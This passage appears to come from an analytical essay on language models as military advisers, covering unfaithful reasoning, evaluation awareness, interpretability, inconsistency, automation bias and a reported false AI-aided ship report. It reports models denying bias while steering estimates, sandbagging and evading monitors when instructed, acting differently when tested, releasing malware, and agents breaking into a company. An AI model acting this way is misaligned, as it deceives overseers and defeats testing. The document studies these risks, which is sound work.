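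These percentages are less certain than they look. Young found that three ways of judging the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A student who has heard that the answer is B may still work out a real argument for B and report it accurately. This is a fair point about faithfulness, but it doesn't much help the admiral, who needs to know that the model's assessment partly echoes his own.

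Recent models often ignore planted hints, so the hint tests reveal less about them. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) instead asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, the donation required an estimate below 40 million. The summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning moves from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly stating that the estimate is honest and ignores the donation. Qwen models often stated openly that they were aiming for an estimate that would help the good cause.

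The task is artificial, and many of the biases that Betley and colleagues measured were small. They also developed their tests mainly on Claude models, so the results don't rank different models fairly. But estimating how likely Borea is to attack is like the giraffe question in that nobody can look up the answer, and a model can reach almost any figure through a series of adjustments that look reasonable. Someone reading the model's reasoning would not find the bias if the model denied it there.

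The problem persists even as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra describes a model that is better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers instructed it to evade their monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. Nobody has shown that it does this without being instructed to. The trade publication Forkast reports that monitors which watch only the model's actions work better with Astra than with its predecessor. This helps with supervising an agent that moves files, but it helps less with a model used as an adviser, because its only action is to give advice.

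### When a model recognises the test

A test shows how a model will behave in service only if the model behaves the same way in both. Models increasingly say that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of such statements rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic withheld full results for the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on an expanded version of its blackmail tests. It explained, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that Haiku had recognised all three scenarios and that it did not trust the model's behaviour there to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

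Newer figures on how often models recognise tests vary with the test and the method. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised it was being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models had. A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognised the test.

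Li and colleagues tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use by showing them 746 transcripts, some of each kind, and asking which were tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three developers of closed models scored highest among that developer's models. Because the models were asked to make this judgment, the results do not show that they make it unprompted or act on it.

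*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that models behaving differently under test could matter for war. Chupilkin asked 20 recent models, each playing a national leader, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a full-scale war. The 32 scenarios combined high or low chances of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. In half the runs, he added a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. This lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average fell from 26.8 to 0.06.

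The sentence also changed which facts most affected the scores. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 when it was included, mainly because the chance of success mattered less. A ministry that announced its test to a model would therefore misjudge both how warlike the model was and which facts influenced it most.

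However, telling a model about a test is different from letting it notice one, and a model may treat the announcement as a request for restraint. Evidence on unprompted recognition is more reassuring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did otherwise, and Anthropic has seen only modest effects. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

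If recognising a test did change a model's behaviour, testers could underestimate the danger. Suppose a model gives reckless advice in 1 per cent of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 per cent of tests. Testers would see reckless advice in 0.2 per cent of tests, a fifth of the real rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

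A model can also make the opposite mistake and, as Li and colleagues note, may behave badly because it takes its surroundings for a simulation in which nothing has consequences. Claude Mythos 5 did something like this when it released malicious software in what it called a simulation. Military crises look a lot like exercises, and a model's training text probably contains far more wargames about nuclear confrontations than records of real ones.

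### What researchers can see inside a model

Engineers learn little from reading a model's weights directly, but they can study its activations, the patterns of numbers that arise inside it as it works. One tool from this field, called interpretability, is the probe, a small program that learns to detect a particular pattern. Li and colleagues cite a probe that detected when an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised a test, without any need to question the model. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's reports, a similar internal analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's main behavioural tests found signs in about 29 per cent of transcripts that the model was considering whether it was being tested.

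Researchers can also change a pattern in a model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it detected a test, then adjusted its activations until it behaved in tests as it did with real users. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone provides, because it shows that the pattern affects behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

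Interpretability methods can now establish that a particular pattern is present in a model and, sometimes, that it influences what the model does. They cannot yet list everything that influenced an answer or certify that a model has no hidden fault. A probe detects only what engineers built it to detect. Aster's engineers could build one for test recognition, but they won't build one for confusion between two types of radar unless someone suspects that fault. Comparing a model before and after a round of training is a broader search, and it worked well in the experiments on hidden traits in synthetic data, but it requires a trustworthy earlier version of the model.

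Faults are also hard to find because outsiders cannot inspect the activations of closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google unless the company lets them. A defence ministry that buys such a model has to negotiate for access or accept the supplier's word about how the model works internally.

### Different advice on the same crisis

Another way to look for faults is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and compare the answers. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) did this using the Taiwan crisis scenario from Lamparth and colleagues. Five models advised the American president in their own words instead of choosing from a list of options. Each model went through 20 simulations, and each simulation collected 20 answers to an identical prompt, giving 190 pairs to compare.

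The researchers compared pairs of answers using BERTScore. A language model turns each word fragment into a list of numbers, or vector, that reflects its meaning in context. The similarity of two fragments with vectors *x* and *y* is the cosine of the angle between them, *x·y* / (|*x*||*y*|). BERTScore matches each fragment with the most similar one in the other answer and combines these similarities into a score *B*, rescaled to run from about 0 to 1. Inconsistency is 1 − *B*, averaged over all 190 pairs. They interpreted an inconsistency of 0.25 or more as meaning that two answers differed at least somewhat in meaning.

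| Inconsistency | What the two texts were |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | A text and a copy with synonyms (average) |
| 0.17 | A text and a copy with its words or sentences rearranged (average) |
| 0.25 | Two Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers with nearly the same three-part plan |
| 0.37 | A text and a similar-looking one with a different meaning (average) |
| 0.39 | Two GPT-3.5 answers that both advised contacting China to calm the crisis |
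| 0.72 | Two GPT-4o mini answers, one sending more ships to ensure "overwhelming force", the other moving the fleet away |

All five models gave answers that differed by more than wording alone could explain. GPT-4 varied most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini least. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduced the variation in the OpenAI models but did not remove it. Even at a temperature of zero, rephrasing the question without changing its meaning produced answers that differed more than equivalent answers would be expected to.

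However, the threshold of 0.25 is low enough to include pairs that give much the same advice, such as the one that scored 0.39. A score above it therefore does not mean that a president would have received contradictory recommendations, though the pair that scored 0.72 shows that this can happen. The study's main experiment covers one crisis, and all its models are now old.

Nobody appears to have repeated the free-text experiment on current models. The closest newer evidence comes from the multiple-choice questions that Jensen and colleagues asked each model five times, with the options shuffled. All five answers were the same on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. DeepSeek's model did this on 42 per cent of prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 13 per cent.

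An officer who asks a model only once cannot see how much its answers vary. If the model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, the officer has a 20 per cent chance of receiving that advice, with no sign that the model usually recommends something milder. Asking five times gives a 67 per cent chance of seeing the threat at least once, and the disagreement between answers is a warning. But repetition cannot expose a fault that appears every time, such as a mislabelled radar. Consistency is also not a sign of good judgement, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

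### Does opaque advice favour action?

SIPRI argues that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting. A recommendation may omit important context, and if the system's workings are hidden, the decision-maker cannot discover the omission. They then act on a cruder picture of the situation than the evidence supports, which makes an escalatory choice more likely. SIPRI adds that a system's fluent conversation can lead people to overestimate what it can do.

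The first half of this argument is convincing. The second half needs another step, because a recommendation to wait can be just as opaque as a recommendation to strike. SIPRI partly supplies that step by citing Rivera and colleagues for the finding that models often chose more escalatory options than people did. But the comparison with people comes from Lamparth and colleagues, not Rivera and colleagues, and its results only partly support that finding.

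A better reason to expect a bias towards action may be that a recommendation to strike names a target and a time, while the context most easily lost in a summary is often a reason to hold back, such as that the launchers move every spring, the radar has a second role, or the source has been wrong before. If so, a commander who cannot see what a model left out will more often be missing a reason to wait than a reason to attack. Some commanders would ignore unexplained advice, however, which would weaken this bias. SIPRI's claim is based on reasoning rather than measurement, but an experiment could test it by giving officers identical recommendations with and without the underlying evidence and counting how many chose to strike.

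### Whether human advisers are any different

Human advisers are opaque too, since nobody can inspect their brains and they also give reasons that are not their real ones. Jensen and colleagues note that experts can disagree starkly about nuclear scenarios. Their study had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether experts who faced the same questions five times would answer consistently more than 43 per cent of the time.

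Human advisers and models differ less in how well a president can question them than it first seems. A president can question both, and can question a model at greater length. Staff can check the evidence that either one cites, such as a photograph or an intercept. It is harder to learn what really produced the judgement. The experiments on hints and giraffes suggest that a model's answer to that question deserves little trust, and people are often wrong about their own motives.

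Colonels and models differ more in their track records, though neither has one in nuclear war. The colleagues of a colonel with 20 years' service know when to discount the colonel's opinion. A model can be tested on thousands more cases than any colonel, but it may perform differently in a crisis. Under Hegseth's timetable, a new model could also replace it before its users had learned when it tends to be wrong.

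Consulting several advisers is less likely to catch a mistake if they share the same faults. Suppose three advisers each have a 10 per cent chance of missing the significance of a radar. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in 1,000. If all three are copies of one model with a fixed blind spot, or officers who took their view from it, they all miss it one time in ten. Buying models from different companies may not make their mistakes independent. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that all four models it tested trusted a methodical-sounding source about as much when its statistics were impossible as when they were valid. Letting the models reason first did not help.

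People share blind spots too, as officials in Washington did about China in 1950. But officers differ in training, temperament and sources, and some usually dissent. An armed force that wants a second opinion on a model's advice should therefore ask someone who has worked from the raw intelligence and has not yet read that advice.

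## Whether people catch the error in time

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report stated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had written it with the help of an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. No other publicly known mistake by a language model has come as close to causing a clash between nuclear powers. The incident bears directly on the third premise, that people do not catch the error before they act. In this case they did catch it, but only after aircraft had taken off.

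### How the false report travelled

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted transmissions, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

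The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Someone who sees a claim in a chat window knows that a chatbot produced it and might ask what it is based on. The same claim in the usual format looks like an analyst's work, so every later reader can reasonably assume that someone else has already checked it.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints the CNN passages that show which of CNN's four anonymous sources gave each detail. All four described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and one of those two and another source said planes were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", which is a guess about China's response.

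CNN did not establish what the ship was carrying. It also did not specify where the ship was bound, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in The Straits Times. It is not publicly known which chatbot the analyst used, what exactly the analyst asked, or why officials looked again. Their reason for looking again matters most, because it would show whether a rule requiring them to re-examine the evidence before any boarding had worked, though very late, or whether the United States was lucky that one sceptical officer happened to ask a question.

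Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN, and The Straits Times reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment. A few days later, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations by inspectors general, who audit government departments from within. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they also asked whether other serious failures in AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed. Their letter relied on press reports, so it does not corroborate the story.

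### What the case illustrates

If the boarding had gone ahead, American commanders would have intended it and known it was a serious step. But they would have believed the ship was carrying nuclear-weapon parts in the middle of a war, while the Chinese government would have seen armed Americans seizing a ship without cause. Any resulting escalation would have been closest to inadvertent, like the sinking of the Borean frigate in the earlier example.

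A model produced a false statement, as language models sometimes do, and the fault seems to have been ordinary unreliability. Nothing published shows that it had a misaligned objective, that synthetic data had distorted its training, or that it had drifted from its instructions, and drift is unlikely in a short exchange with a chatbot. Misalignment is still possible. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that decision-support systems may give operators the answers they want, and an analyst looking for smuggled weapons might have phrased the question in a way that invited that answer. Settling this would require the transcript, which is not public.

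Readers of the finished report apparently could not tell that a model had supplied its central claim. This kind of opacity was a bigger problem than nobody being able to read the neural network's weights.

One caught error is very weak evidence of how often people catch such errors. Even if they caught only one in 20, a case picked at random would have a 5 per cent chance of being one they caught. The known cases are also not a random sample, because a military can keep a cancelled operation secret more easily than a boarding.

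An American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab in February after checks failed to catch bad information, which may have come from software or from people. The senators' letter cites reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) puts the death toll at more than 150 and cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame humans instead. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. Retired general Jack Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

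### Automation bias

Psychologists studied automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, long before language models existed. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. When the aid failed to announce a problem, students who had it missed the problem about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students working alone. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges showed it was wrong and they knew the gauges were reliable.

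Two follow-up studies from the same research group tested ways to reduce these errors. Pairs of people made both kinds of mistake as often as individuals did. Training people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed but not the number of unannounced problems they missed. People made fewer errors when they were told they would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance.

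The largest experiment on a military task is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice, said to come from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. The researchers also measured each person's knowledge of AI and experience using it.

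People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own judgement also affected whether they took the advice.

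The participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. A one-word label on an aircraft is much less persuasive than a page of fluent analysis that cites classified intercepts, so the experiment may understate the bias that a chatbot can produce. But professional analysts are trained to question sources.

Automation bias could explain why the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer about the Chinese ship, but it less easily explains why anyone else did. If the report's readers did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, they were trusting a colleague and a familiar format, as intelligence staffs do every day. Training them to be wary of AI would not have helped unless something in the report had given them reason to suspect its use.

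### People who doubted the machine, and people who fired

People caught two well-known false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president. Within minutes, officers had checked directly with the warning satellites and radars and found that none had detected any missiles. A simulated attack meant for testing had got into the live warning system.

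Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to judge the warning without ground radar, which could not confirm a launch for several more minutes. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system because it was new. Horowitz recounts that Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. The false alarm was probably caused by sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the sensors registered as missile exhaust.

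On 23 March 2003, a Patriot air-defence system in Kuwait misclassified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and its crew shot the aircraft down without catching the error. The British inquiry found that the Tornado's identification equipment had not worked and that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little access to the wider picture of the air battle. They had about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

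Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriots had operated largely automatically, a design suited to much heavier missile attacks than Iraq's. It added that about 60 Patriot units had been deployed while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, giving the Patriots millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. With that many chances, even a tiny error rate could produce several shootdowns.

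| Case | Time available | Independent evidence | Relevant training | What people expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Minutes | Satellites and radars they could check directly | To confirm a warning with the sensors | No attack in particular, since there was no acute crisis |
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | None yet | Technical knowledge of the system | A real attack would involve far more missiles |
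| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | Very little | To react fast and trust the system | Iraqi missiles |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Not known, but long enough to re-examine the evidence | The intelligence behind the report | Not known | Not known, but the United States was at war with Iran |

Time mattered, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Petrov caught the error with only minutes to decide. The risk of waiting probably mattered too. If the Patriot crew held fire and the missile was real, the missile could kill them. A cargo ship at 15 knots travels 360 nautical miles in a day, and aircraft can follow it. Unless the ship was about to reach port, American commanders could probably have delayed the boarding for several hours with little risk.

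Petrov noticed that the warning did not look like the attack he had been taught to expect. That test would have failed at NORAD in 1979, where the false attack looked realistic because somebody had designed it to. Staff there caught the error by checking the sensors, which worked no matter how plausible the attack looked. A language model's mistakes are more like the 1979 false alarm, because a model trained on human writing tends to produce claims that sound like what a person would write. An officer who relies on noticing that something looks odd will often miss them.

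American officers fighting a war with Iran may have found it easy to believe that a ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear components. In April, the United States detained a ship that the former ambassador Nikki Haley said was travelling from China to Iran and was linked to shipments of chemicals for missiles. The Star's *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift' for Iran* (2026) reports that Beijing objected to "any malicious association". Nothing published connects that ship with the false report, and it is not clear which came first. But people who have heard such accusations may be less likely to question a similar one, a tendency called confirmation bias.

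Crews with modern equipment can still be misled by what they expect to see. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 during an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile like others the Houthis had fired. Link 16, a network that ships and aircraft use to share data, had failed for about three hours that evening, and observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators used the phrase "expectation and false belief" to describe the crew's assumption that Link 16 and the identification system were working.

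These are a few famous cases that differ in many ways at once, so they cannot show how much each factor contributes. But they suggest that having a person present offers little protection if that person has no other evidence, has learned to trust the machine and already expects what it reports.

### Whether trust improves with experience

Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, in what he calls a "hype period", and perhaps too little later, in a "trust gap", before experience calibrates their trust to how well the technology performs. If he is right, automation bias in the use of chatbots should fall as armed forces gain experience with them.

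Poor calibration can waste far more time than a check would take. Suppose, for example, that checking a report takes one hour and a missed error wastes 200 hours of other people's work. Checking then saves time on average if more than one report in 200, or 0.5 per cent, contains an error that the check would find.

During a hype period, an analyst thinks the error rate is 0.1 per cent and does not check reports, but the true rate is 2 per cent. Missed errors waste an average of 4 hours per report, while a check would take 1 hour. Later the true rate falls to 0.1 per cent, but the analyst, having missed errors before, still assumes it is 2 per cent and spends an hour checking each report to save an average of 12 minutes.

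How well analysts calibrate their trust matters much less when the stakes are very high. If a missed error could start a clash between nuclear powers, it might be as bad as wasting 10 million hours. A one-hour check would then be worthwhile at any error rate above one in 10 million, so both the trusting analyst and the suspicious one should check. Horowitz makes a similar point when he contrasts a calculator that splits a restaurant bill with an algorithm that looks for missile launches. An armed force can therefore require a check on any report that might lead to force against a nuclear-armed state, without waiting for its staff to develop well-calibrated trust.

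Horowitz and Kahn's results are consistent with experience improving people's judgement of AI advice, but their study compared different people at one point in time. People with the most background in AI may have been more careful to begin with. To show that experience improves judgement, researchers would have to follow the same users for months or years.

Many American military users are also new. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) reports the Pentagon technology chief as saying that the number of people using commercial AI tools through GenAI.mil rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. At least 94 per cent of the June users had therefore been on the platform for about six months or less. Some had surely used chatbots at home, but Horowitz and Kahn found the most automation bias among people with a little experience.

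A stronger objection is that models change before users can learn their faults, especially if the Pentagon adopts new ones within a month of release. Suppose an analyst reads ten AI-assisted reports each working day, one report in 500 contains a serious error, and the model is replaced after three months. In that time the analyst reads about 600 reports, and there is a 30 per cent chance that none contains a serious error. If people later discover only one in 20 of the errors, the chance that the analyst never hears of one rises to 94 per cent. Most analysts would therefore consider the model reliable by the time it was replaced.

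Experience improves judgement only if people find out when they were wrong. The Patriot system had been in service for nearly two decades by 2003, so the army had plenty of experience with it, but drills that rarely include false alarms teach a crew that every alarm is real. Intelligence analysts get even less feedback, because they may never learn what a ship was carrying if nobody boarded it.

An armed force could pool its analysts' experience instead of leaving each to learn alone. A thousand analysts reading ten reports a day would read 600,000 in three months, containing about 1,200 serious errors. If investigators found even 60 of those errors, they could warn every analyst about the kinds of question the model gets wrong. Some lessons also apply to later models, such as the need to look up any source that a chatbot cites. However, pooling experience requires shared records and people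 to study them. Schuler reports CNN's finding that American military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

Better models may also make people worse at spotting the errors that remain. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had participants look for objects such as tools in cluttered images, a task like screening luggage. Participants missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. That works out to 35 missed objects per 1,000 images when objects were common and 3 when they were rare. With a more reliable model, people would therefore probably miss fewer errors in total, even though they would catch a smaller share of them.

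Finally, catching an error requires people with the skill to check the AI's work. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that staff who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. In targeting, skilled people were scarce before language models arrived. Shanahan, cited in The Decoder, says that targeting declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

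### What would have stopped the ship report earlier

Biddle stresses that the model nearly misled the United States even under direct human supervision. The Pentagon's principles requiring military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable also did not stop the false claim from circulating.

The analyst could most easily have caught the error by opening the documents behind the claim before writing the report. Asking the chatbot for its reasons would have been less reliable, because models' explanations often leave out what influenced their answers. If the manifest or an intercept had plainly named the cargo, checking the claim might have taken minutes. But if the cargo had both civilian and nuclear uses, such as a special alloy, the analyst would also have needed a specialist.

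Having specialists examine the evidence helps prevent such mistakes only if decision-makers are willing to listen to them. In a 2002 case that did not involve AI, American intelligence agencies judged that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were for enriching uranium, although experts at the Department of Energy thought them better suited to rockets. The experts were right, but the claim about the tubes became part of the public case for invading Iraq.

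A label on the report would have helped its readers, but a general notice that the author had used AI might soon become useless. If staff have to run all their work through AI, as one official told Vincent, every report would carry the same notice. It would be more useful to label the claim itself, stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that no person had confirmed it, so that readers could see which sentence to question.

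A second reviewer might not have caught the error by reading the finished report, since the pairs in the cockpit experiments did no better than individuals. The reviewer would have had to start from the manifest and the intercepts, preferably before seeing the chatbot's conclusion. If an agency produced 100,000 AI-assisted reports a year and each review took four hours, reviewing them all this way would require more than 200 full-time reviewers. If only 200 of the reports could lead to the use of force against a nuclear-armed state, reviewing those would take 800 hours, less than half of one person's working year.

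It is hard to decide in advance which 200 they are, because an analyst may not realise that a routine report about cargo will lead to a boarding. The safest time to check a report is therefore when a commander first proposes to act on it, before any aircraft take off. American officials eventually made much the same check on the ship report. Doing it earlier would have taken a few hours, and would have removed the risk that a pilot or boarding party started an incident while officials were still reading.

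Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon name one person accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They also call for human review at every stage of targeting, records of the model's reasoning, and better training. The cockpit experiments support accountability and training. But the chatbot that misidentified the cargo was answering an analyst's question, and nothing published suggests that it recommended force or generated a target, so the accountability rule might not have applied. To cover such cases, the rule would have to apply to any intelligence that a commander uses to justify force, whatever software helped produce it.

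The senators want standards that keep every AI-generated error out of circulated intelligence. No agency could guarantee this, and none has kept out every human error. A more realistic rule would forbid using force against a nuclear-armed state until someone has checked the original evidence. This rule allows for some false reports getting through.

Such a rule works much better for a slow-moving ship than for a warning that missiles are about to launch, because nobody can assemble a team to reread the intelligence when there are only minutes to decide. The officers at NORAD could check their warning quickly because the satellites and radars were already running and they had a direct line to the people who operated them.

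## How the other side reads and answers the error

If forces act on an error before anyone catches it, the country they hit may let the attack pass, protest or strike back. States often hold back, as the United States did when it lost a spy plane over Cuba in 1962. But at least one government has answered an error with a nuclear threat. In 2016 a news site falsely reported that Israel had threatened to attack Pakistan with nuclear weapons. According to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. The minister's threat was only a message, so the case is weak evidence of how a government would respond to a real attack.

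### Why a malfunction looks like an order

A missile does the same damage whether a general ordered the launch or a faulty system caused it, so the victim has to guess which happened. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai discuss this problem in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports Sisson's warning that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under an intruder's control. The country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered it.

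The victim of a cyberattack may not know which country it came from. Hugging Face discovered the July break-in by OpenAI's agents but did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research group EleutherAI, as saying that if the model had been Chinese, the break-in "would be considered an act of cyberwarfare". If she is right, the same intrusion could be treated as a company's mistake or a hostile act, depending on the model's country of origin.

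A misreading could have serious consequences if the intruder entered a system that also serves nuclear forces. Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that American policy seems to leave open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, possibly including cyberattacks.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI. If states adopted it, a government whose model failed for ordinary reasons would have reason to suspect sabotage.

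### Why an apology may not be believed

If Aster attacks Borea by mistake, its natural response is to tell Borea so. But if Aster had attacked on purpose and then feared retaliation, it would have the same reason to call the attack a mistake.

Suppose Borea thinks the attack is equally likely to have been deliberate or mistaken. It expects Aster to apologise after 95 per cent of mistakes and 60 per cent of deliberate attacks. If Aster apologises, the probability that the attack was deliberate is, by Bayes' rule, (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 39 per cent. The apology lowers Borea's suspicion by only 11 percentage points.

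An apology is more convincing if Aster also makes a sacrifice, such as grounding the unit responsible and letting Borean officers inspect the system's records. Suppose Aster would do this after half of its mistakes but after only 5 per cent of its deliberate attacks.

| Borea's estimate that the attack was deliberate | Before any apology | After words alone | After grounding and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
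| Calm period | 50% | 39% | 9% |
| Crisis | 90% | 85% | 47% |

In a crisis, even an apology backed by an inspection leaves Borea almost evenly divided between believing that Aster made an error and believing that it acted deliberately. The inspection may also be less persuasive than in this invented example, because an engineer cannot find a fault in a neural network by reading it, and Aster could have altered the records. Aster would also be reluctant to show a hostile military how its system fails.

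### Signals of restraint

A captain who wants to avoid a fight can slow down or turn away, and the opposing captain will usually understand. Software that looks for threats may register only that the ship is still in range. And if Aster's uncrewed boats hold their fire, Borea cannot tell whether an admiral chose restraint or the software failed to recognise a target.

RAND used a wargame to explore these problems in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020). The players had AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, though replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. They expect machines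 to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

Players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. A rival who knows that retaliation is automatic may hesitate to attack deliberately. But the threat cannot deter an unintended attack, and the setting removes the person who might have chosen not to retaliate.

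The study was exploratory, and one wargame can show that a chain of events is possible but not how likely it is. The players also knew that nobody would die. The game concerned machines that act quickly in the field, so it provides little evidence about slower failures, such as a commander believing a false intelligence report.

A later experiment found less effect from AI. For *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran crisis games in early 2023 and randomly varied a rival great power's level of AI. This had no observable effect on the players' strategy. The finding is compatible with RAND's result, because a player can stay calm on learning that a rival has AI and still lose control of an exchange between fast machines. A separate RAND study for the US Air Force found that a single technology is typically an enabler of deterrence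 failure, not its main cause, and that the risk is greatest where several technologies combine.

### A simple model of action and reaction

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, modelled arms races with a pair of equations. In his model, each country's arms spending rises in response to its rival's, while the cost of weapons restrains it. Spending levels off if the restraint is stronger than the response to the rival, and otherwise keeps growing.

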